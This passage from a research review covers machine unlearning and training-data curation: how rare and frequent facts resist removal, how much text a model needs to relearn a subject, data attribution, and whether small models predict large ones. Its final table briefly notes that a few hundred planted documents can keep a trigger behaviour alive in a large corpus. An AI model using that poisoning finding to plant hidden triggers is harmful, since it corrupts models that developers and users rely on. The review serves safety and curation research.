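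The answer also depends on whether the goal is to match a model retrained without the deleted pages or to remove the facts themselves. Suppose a model answers a question about a common fact correctly 95% of the time and one about a rare fact 90% of the time. After retraining without one page about each, it might score 95% and 10%. To match the retrained model, unlearning must leave accuracy on the common fact unchanged and lower accuracy on the rare one by 80 points. To remove both facts, it must lower accuracy on the common one by nearly 95 points, even though the model also learned that fact from many other pages.

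The retraining standard is suitable when a person wants a company to delete their data, but not when many documents contain the same dangerous knowledge, because a model could meet the standard and still retain all the knowledge the developer wanted to remove.

Language researchers also use "memorized" to mean that a model can reproduce text word for word. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou (2024) argue in *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own* that unlearning should treat each passage according to how well the model has memorized it. Krishnan and colleagues describe that work as showing that verbatim memorization made passages harder to unlearn. This is compatible with frequent knowledge being harder to remove, because Wei, Godbole and colleagues found with inserted text that models memorize repeated passages more readily.

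A theoretical study reaches yet another conclusion. Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, argue that stronger memorization can make forgetting easier. They ask whether gradient ascent on the forget set, combined with ordinary training on the retain set, moves the parameters away from where training left them. A simplified version with one direction of movement shows the idea. Let $w_k$ be the distance from the original parameters after $k$ steps, and let $h_r$ and $h_f$ be the curvature of the retain and forget losses in that direction. With a learning rate of $\eta$ and a weight of $b$ on forgetting,

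$$w_{k+1} = \left[1 - \eta(1-b)h_r + \eta b h_f\right]w_k.$$

Suppose $b$ is 0.3. If both sets depend equally on this direction, with curvature $h$, the factor in brackets is $1 - 0.4\eta h$, and at a small learning rate, training on the retain set pulls the model back. If only the forget set depends on the direction, the factor is $1 + 0.3\eta h$, and the model moves further away with each step.

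Chang and Khanna expect examples with unusual details to be easier to forget because they depend more on directions of their own. They proved a version of this for a small network trained on artificial images. Their result doesn't contradict the experiments on photographs, which come from another study Khanna co-authored, because moving away from the original parameters doesn't guarantee that a model forgets cleanly or matches a retrained one.

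### Connections and wording

The theory suggests that how hard a fact is to unlearn depends on its connections to other knowledge as well as its frequency. Zhao and colleagues found that unlearning was harder when the network represented the forget and retain sets similarly. Connections within the forget set may make unlearning easier.

Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tried to remove knowledge of Harry Potter and of US senators from models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. They scored each question by how closely the people and things it named were connected to the main figures in the source text. Before unlearning, models did better on questions with higher connection scores, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. One unlearning method, training on generic replacements for the real text, left the correlation weaker but still positive. Another, gradient ascent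 with a penalty for changing other outputs, made it negative (−0.14 to −0.25), so models then tended to do worse on questions with higher connection scores.

Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share parameters with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent damages those parameters repeatedly. This could explain why their result differs from that of Krishnan and colleagues, who unlearned separate facts about unrelated people. However, the score depends on the question's wording as well as the fact, and naming one more character can raise it.

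How a fact appears in the training text also affects how hard it is to remove. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) fine-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on facts about invented people. Facts learned from three differently worded descriptions were easier to unlearn than facts learned from only one. A fact was much harder to remove when the models had learned it from a passage that also contained facts to keep.

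A rare fact often has both disadvantages for unlearning, because it may appear in one wording, in the middle of a page about other things. This makes it less certain that the rarest facts are the easiest to remove. But variety of wording can't be the whole explanation, since Krishnan and colleagues' frequent biographies came in about ten wordings each and were still harder to unlearn.

### Knowledge from fine-tuning is easier to remove

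Many unlearning tests use invented facts so researchers know exactly what the model learned and when. TOFU, a widely used benchmark, contains 20 questions about each of 200 fictitious authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on these authors and then try to make it forget some of them.

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, tried to remove two kinds of knowledge from models: knowledge of real people and landmarks, learned in pretraining, and knowledge of invented ones, which they had added by fine-tuning. They used two models that process both images and text, with about 7 and 8 billion parameters. With the same unlearning settings, performance on the invented subjects collapsed within the first pass through the forget set, while performance on the real ones declined much more slowly.

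One reason is that unlearning can undo recent fine-tuning by moving the parameters back to where they were. Chew and colleagues point out that restoring the parameters from before fine-tuning would remove the invented facts without damaging anything the model knew earlier. There is no such earlier version to restore for knowledge that a model picked up throughout pretraining. Chew and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, removing pretrained knowledge must damage some other knowledge.

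A method's success on TOFU may therefore overstate how well it would remove real hazardous knowledge. Part of the apparent success may be ordinary forgetting, since Bordt and colleagues found that further training on unrelated text can erase a model's advantage on questions it saw earlier. *PULSE* (2025) had already warned that the common benchmarks test only knowledge added by fine-tuning.

This is a reason for caution about the results on wording, which came from fine-tuned models. It doesn't undermine the findings of Krishnan and colleagues, whose models learned both the invented biographies and the real facts in pretraining. The comparison by Chew and colleagues also doesn't control for frequency. Famous landmarks probably appear in pretraining data far more often than the invented ones appeared in fine-tuning, which could explain some of the difference.

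Researchers can test unlearning on obscure real facts instead of invented ones. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) uses questions on niche historical subjects, such as the Cod Wars between Britain and Iceland and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, after checking that models can answer them correctly. These subjects are less prominent than Harry Potter, though many web pages discuss them.

### Relearning cost

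A model can fail a direct question and still hold the information, so researchers also measure *relearning cost*, which is how much further training on the removed subject a model needs to recover. Glarou and Jaggi measured how many tokens of medical papers each of their models had to train on to match an unfiltered model's loss on similar papers.

They compared filtering with two additions to it. One was RMU, which they applied after pretraining. The other was their own method, DETER, which suppresses the subject during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered corpus, the software took one gradient ascent step on medical documents that the filter had removed. These are the results for models with about 1 billion parameters:

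| Method | Increase in medical loss | Increase in biology loss | Tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with DETER | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

The two loss columns show how much worse each model predicted the correct answers to test questions than the unfiltered model did, before any relearning. RMU raised the medical loss most, but the model needed only about 50% more text to recover than after filtering alone. With DETER, it needed about 20 times more. A model's initial loss on a subject is therefore a poor guide to how much text it will need to relearn that subject.

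Another of their experiments shows this even more clearly. An optimizer keeps running averages of past gradients, and DETER normally keeps separate ones for suppression and ordinary training. When a 113-million-parameter model was trained with shared averages instead, its loss on medical papers rose by 10.99 rather than 0.47, but nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of relearning. Its loss on biology text also rose more, by 25.6 rather than 0.57.

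How quickly a model relearns something is an imperfect measure of what knowledge remains after unlearning. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that relearning tests can add knowledge, so a quick recovery doesn't prove that the knowledge was already there. The filtered model also recovered quickly, although it had seen little medical text.

The measure is more informative when researchers compare an unlearned model with a filtered one. If the unlearned model recovers much faster, it probably retained some of the knowledge. If it recovers much more slowly, as with DETER, missing knowledge probably doesn't fully explain the delay, because the filtered model also lacked most of that knowledge. Suppression seems to make the subject harder to learn as well.

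DETER's advantage over RMU grew with model size. The number of tokens needed to recover the unlearned knowledge rose from 0.39 million at 113 million parameters to 2.09 million at 1 billion, while for RMU it stayed between 0.15 and 0.17 million. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the largest model had trained on, and every model eventually recovered the knowledge. DETER also reduced the models' knowledge of biology, though by less than RMU did at the largest size.

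These tests used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and Glarou and Jaggi don't claim that the trend would continue in larger models or for real hazards. Medicine is also a common subject. The filter removed 20% of the corpus, and the suppression steps used documents that made up 5% of it. A rare subject would supply far fewer documents for suppression, and the experiments don't show whether those would be enough.

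## Can one predict which capabilities survive when a corpus is curated?

Developers can make a rough forecast of what a model will still be able to do after they curate its corpus. Forecasts should be more reliable for a whole subject than for a single rare fact, because errors about individual facts partly average out. The findings so far suggest a procedure with four steps:

1. Count the relevant exposures left in the curated corpus.
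2. Compare that count with what a model of the planned size needs.
3. Estimate how much the model could learn from related text.
4. Train small models with and without the material to check the forecast.

### Counting what is left

The count should come from the curated corpus itself. Multiplying the original count by a filter's average miss rate can give a wrong estimate, because filters miss some things more often than others. The software that Cohen and colleagues used to find and replace names missed 10–13% of them, and it was more likely to miss rare names.

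For facts, entity annotation works better than searching for exact names. *LMEnt* (2025) presents a version of English Wikipedia with 7.3 million marked mentions of people, places and other entities, including pronouns. Researchers can look up every passage about an entity, whatever name the passage uses, and see when each one appeared in training. This lets them count a model's exposures to the entity and measure the gaps between them. *NanoKnow* (2026) describes a similar resource that identifies which questions have answers in FineWeb-Edu.

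To predict whether a model will keep a skill, developers may also need to count the text that works against that skill. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained an 11.5-million-parameter model on web text and tested whether it continued "Sue cried because" with "she". It was right 94% of the time by step 925 but almost never by step 3,500, although the training data hadn't changed. The corpus used "he" more often overall, and a general preference for "he" had displaced the rule of matching the pronoun to the name. When they trained the model on children's stories, which contain many examples of the rule, it kept the rule in all nine runs.

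To test the cause, Li and Sreedhar changed "an" to "a" before vowels in part of the stories. The model chose "an" correctly 96% of the time when correct examples outnumbered wrong ones by 23 to one, 67% when the numbers were about equal, and 13% when wrong examples outnumbered correct ones by nine to one. The share of examples that supported a rule thus predicted whether the rule survived, but Li and Sreedhar couldn't predict exactly where the boundary would fall. In the public Pythia models, the loss of the pronoun rule shrank as model size increased and disappeared by 410 million parameters.

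### A worked example

Suppose that a filter removes 90% of the text on a topic. Smith and colleagues fitted straight lines to their recall scores as well as the S-shaped curve described earlier. On average, the score fell by 0.080 for each tenfold drop in the number of works on a topic. Within the Llama family, it rose by 0.224 for each tenfold increase in parameters. The filter would therefore cost about eight points out of 100, and a model larger by a factor of

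$$10^{0.080/0.224} \approx 2.3$$

would make up for it.

These slopes are averages. The S-shaped curve is steepest at a score of 0.5, where its slopes are a quarter of the fitted coefficients, or 0.115 for works and 0.37 for parameters. At that point the filter would lower the score by about 11.5 points, and a model about twice as large would offset the loss.

The same curve gives the number of works $S$ that a topic needs for a model with $P$ billion parameters to score 0.5:

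$$\log_{10} S = \frac{5.19 - 1.48\log_{10}P}{0.46}.$$

That is about 220,000 works for a 70-billion-parameter model and 800 for a 400-billion-parameter one. If a filter had the same effect as reducing a topic from 10,000 works to 1,000, the larger model's score would fall from 0.62 to 0.51.

The threshold that Gu and colleagues measured implies a more abrupt loss. If a fact becomes ten times rarer, it may drop below the threshold, and a model would then need to be about 7.4 times larger to learn it ($10^{1/1.152}$). The recall curve is better suited to a whole topic, whose facts vary in frequency, while the threshold is better suited to a single fact.

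Developers can also use the threshold to protect knowledge. Gu and colleagues added short summaries to Wikipedia biographies, such as a name followed by a birth date and an occupation, while keeping the biographies' total share of the data at 10%. With summaries equal to 30% of the original biographies' length, a 410-million-parameter model learned about 20 times as many facts as it did without them.

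### Why filtering experiments find larger effects

If developers increase parameters and tokens together, a model 2.3 times larger needs about five times as much compute. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtering out medicine caused far larger slowdowns, 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal.

One reason is that those filters aimed to remove nearly everything. If every tenfold cut in text multiplies the compute needed by five, a 30-fold slowdown corresponds to removing about 99% of the text. A 7,000-fold slowdown would require removing 99.9996%, which seems unlikely for a classifier that disagreed with its reference labels on 11% of tokens, so other differences must matter too.

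The evidence from Smith and colleagues is also observational. An imprecise proxy, such as the number of scholarly works, usually makes a slope look flatter than it is.

New works add new facts as well as repeating old ones, so each fact's frequency may grow more slowly than the number of works. If it grows only with the square root, a topic with 100 times as many works repeats each fact only ten times as often. Removing 90% of the text at random cuts the exposures to each fact tenfold, which would then be like moving to a topic with one-hundredth as many works. On the straight-line fit, the loss would be 16 points instead of eight.

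Finally, the experiments measured different things. Smith and colleagues scored scholarly references, while the slowdowns are calculated from loss on medical text, and that loss also depends on vocabulary and style. A modest increase in loss can correspond to a very large reduction in compute.

Eight points is therefore probably a low estimate for removing 90% of a topic, though popular topics have more papers to choose from, which biases the estimate upward.

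### What related text can supply

A model may still learn a fact after a developer removes the sentences that state it from the training data. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained a small model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and tested it on multiple-choice questions about facts such as the capital of Poland. For each fact the model had learned, they removed every sentence that mentioned both entities in the fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one, unless that name was very common. Then they trained a second model on the remaining text.

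Among 3,221 facts with at least ten supporting sentences, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The first model answered about 660 of them correctly. The second failed on 261 of those but still answered the other 400 or so correctly, perhaps by using related facts, guessing, or learning from sentences the filter had missed.

The total fell by only about 100, so the second model must also have correctly answered about 160 questions that the first got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing "Warsaw" from the corpus stopped it from competing with the right answer to questions about other capitals. Chance may also have contributed, because they trained each model only once.

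Some grammar depended more on direct examples. Words such as "anymore" usually need a negative. When the researchers removed sentences that used these words in this way, models trained on 5.6 billion tokens of other text scored 54% on them, down from 86% and close to the 50% expected from guessing. A model can therefore fail to learn a general rule if a filter removes all its clear examples.

Developers could estimate how much related text contributes to a particular skill by measuring the ratio $\tau$ at several model sizes and then using it in the formula that Marosi and Antal tested on chess.

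### Checking a forecast by retraining

A retraining experiment should separate the effect of removing particular facts from the effect of having less text. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes a design that does this, for testing whether models can recall in Persian what they learned in English. One version of the Persian corpus leaves out sentences that mention both a tested fact's subject and its answer, and another leaves out every sentence that mentions the subject. A control version leaves out randomly chosen sentences but keeps all those about the tested facts. The experiment by Kandpal and colleagues had no such control.

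Full retraining takes a lot of compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports using about 5,700 GPU-hours to check by retraining which sentences had influenced models' grammar. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a method that needs less. It starts from a partly trained Olmo 2 model, edits the next batch of data and continues training, for 500 steps with the one-billion-parameter model or 150 steps with the seven-billion-parameter model. This can show whether the edit changes what the model learns at that point, but not whether the difference would last to the end of training.

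### Tracing a capability to its documents

*Data attribution* methods estimate which training examples contributed to a model's behaviour, which could help developers decide what to count. One such method, influence functions, gives training example $z$ this score for its effect on test example $z'$:

$$I(z,z') = \nabla L(z')^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

The two gradients, $\nabla L(z)$ and $\nabla L(z')$, describe how changing the parameters would affect the loss on each example. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the average training loss. The score is high if a change that lowers the loss on one example also lowers it on the other, with more weight on directions in which the training loss is flat. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of language models. The full matrix is also too large to invert, so researchers approximate it.

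Sindlinger and colleagues tested three approximations on facts that their models had lost after filtering. With the most consistent one, only 19% of the ten highest-ranked Wikipedia sentences mentioned both entities in the fact, while 66% mentioned just one. But for one grammatical rule, up to 86% of the top-ranked sentences were direct examples of the rule.

A sentence can influence an answer without stating it, for instance by making "Paris" a more likely word. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) reports that, for an 8-billion-parameter model and a corpus of 160 billion tokens, its attribution method was better at finding text that affected the model's predictions, but a keyword search was better at finding text that stated the facts. Developers therefore need both kinds of search, although the two methods agreed more as models grew.

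Attribution is least useful for facts that a model has barely learned. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that near-chance accuracy limits what attribution can reveal. They also warn that an example's past contribution doesn't determine what would happen if developers changed the data. In one experiment they cite, removing the 10% of documents that most influenced toxic output reduced toxicity by at most 10%.

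*Datamodels* are an alternative that predicts performance directly from the choice of training data. In the simplest version, the predicted loss on a test example is a sum over the examples in the training set $D$:

$$\hat f(D) = \sum_{i\in D}\tau_i,$$

where $\tau_i$ is the estimated contribution of example $i$. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested such models on image classifiers. On ImageNet, the correlation between predicted and actual losses across different training subsets was at most 0.21. They attribute this partly to the estimation methods and partly to randomness in training.

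### Comparing a model with its corpus

*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) compares models' predictions with counts from their training data. If a phrase appears 100 times in the corpus and "the" follows it 40 times, the phrase's *empirical next-token distribution* gives "the" a probability of 40%. A model with unlimited capacity that perfectly minimized its training loss would reproduce these probabilities.

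Izzo tested Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters on about 84,000 phrases, chosen to cover a wide range of lengths and frequencies. The predictions matched the counts almost perfectly for about 20% of the phrases. The worst-matched tenth appeared a median of two times in the corpus, compared with 3,573 for all the phrases.

This doesn't mean the models did badly on rare text. If a phrase appears once, the empirical distribution gives a probability of 100% to whatever came next, even if many other continuations would make sense. A model that spreads its probability among plausible continuations predicts new text better. The comparison therefore can't show whether a model failed to learn a rare fact or correctly avoided memorizing a chance continuation.

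Izzo also found rare phrases that models predicted fairly well, such as software error messages and numbered lists. These follow common formats, so a model can learn to predict them from similar text. That ability would be more likely to survive curation than the ability to recall an equally rare date that nothing else in the corpus suggests.

### Why single-document tests mislead

Two models trained on the same data can give different answers because the order of the data and the starting parameters vary. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence scores also vary between training runs. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 50% of training runs, and in 40% after researchers remove one document from the data. Measuring that drop with a standard error of two percentage points would take about 1,200 runs with the document and 1,200 without it. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis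 and Estimation* (2022) explains that halving the standard error would take four times as many runs.

Averaging helps if researchers can do enough training runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports a test with a small network that predicted measurements of concrete. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing single examples approached 90% as the number of runs reached the hundreds. No developer could train hundreds of frontier models for this purpose.

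Adding up the effects of removing single documents can wrongly predict the effect of removing them all, even if each effect is measured perfectly. Suppose a model needs three documents that state a fact to learn it. If the corpus has 20 such documents, removing any one has no effect, so the sum wrongly predicts that a filter could remove all 20 without harm. If the corpus has only three, removing any one prevents the model from learning the fact, so the sum counts the same failure three times.

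Datamodels fitted to random halves of the corpus have a related problem. Only about one in a million random halves would omit all 20 documents, as a thorough filter would, so the data used to fit the datamodel would almost never include that case.

*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) reports that influence estimates for groups of examples correlated with the actual effects but usually understated them. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) adds a term for each pair of examples, which brought estimates closer to the results of retraining. For curation decisions, it is more direct to train a model without the whole group that a filter would remove.

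### Can small models stand in for large ones?

Small models often give a good indication of which corpus is better overall. Khaddaj and colleagues trained models on ten datasets and compared their losses on six tests. Results from 57-million-parameter models correlated closely with those from 760-million-parameter models, though the smaller models used 175 times less compute. On some tasks, the small models' losses were informative even when their accuracy was no better than guessing. But 40-million-parameter models predicted larger models' results poorly on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering tests.

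Training settings can also change the result. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that a slightly higher learning rate could reverse which of two datasets looked better. Training the small models at a very low learning rate raised the rank correlation between their ordering of 23 datasets and that of tuned 1-billion-parameter models to above 0.95. But these rankings are based on average loss, which barely reflects rare facts. A low learning rate might even hide small models' tendency to forget rare examples, since it reduces the overwriting that causes it.

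*DataDecide* (2025) covers 25 corpora and models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters. It reports that small models predicted MMLU results with fairly little compute, but that SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning, was hard to predict at every size.

A more basic problem with rare material is that a small model may never learn it, as Huang and colleagues found with their rarest tasks. Gu and colleagues warn that a small model's performance on a small domain may be a poor predictor of a larger model's.

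Their threshold shows how a test could fail. It was about one token in a million for a 70-million-parameter model, and extrapolating to 7 billion parameters gives about one in 200 million. Suppose that a fact makes up one token in 10 million:

| Text about the fact | Share of tokens | 70-million-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kept | 1 in 10 million | Not learned | Learned |
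| 90% removed | 1 in 100 million | Not learned | Learned |
| 99% removed | 1 in 1 billion | Not learned | Not learned |

The small model would show no effect from either filter, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the removed text didn't matter. Making the fact about 200 times as frequent in the small model's data would place it at the same distance from the threshold. The small model would then keep the fact after the first filter and lose it after the second. But this correction relies on an exponent measured with invented biographies, so it would need checking at several model sizes.

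Small models are also noisier. Izzo found that, on average, 70-million-parameter models from different training runs differed more from one another than from the corpus counts. The reverse was true of the larger models in that comparison.

### What is likely to survive

These forecasts apply to recall and skill without outside documents:

| Capability | Expected effect of curation | Strength of evidence |
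|---|---|---|
| Isolated fact | Usually lost if every source goes and nothing else suggests the answer. A partial cut matters most near the model's threshold. | Moderate. Many studies link frequency to recall, but retraining tests use small models and single-fact results are noisy. |
| Specialist domain | Declines gradually with partial removal and steeply with near-total removal. Some ability remains where related text helps. | Fairly strong for models with up to about 7 billion parameters, but untested in public at frontier scale. |
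| Shared procedure | Usually survives the loss of particular documents, but can fail if a filter removes nearly all direct examples or leaves mostly contrary ones. | Moderate for common procedures such as arithmetic and grammar, and weak for rare practical skills. |
| Distinctive trigger | Can survive if a few hundred planted documents remain, even in a much larger corpus. Probably lost if too few remain. | Strong for the few simple behaviours that Souly and colleagues tested, with up to 13 billion parameters. Weak for models trained on far more tokens per parameter. |
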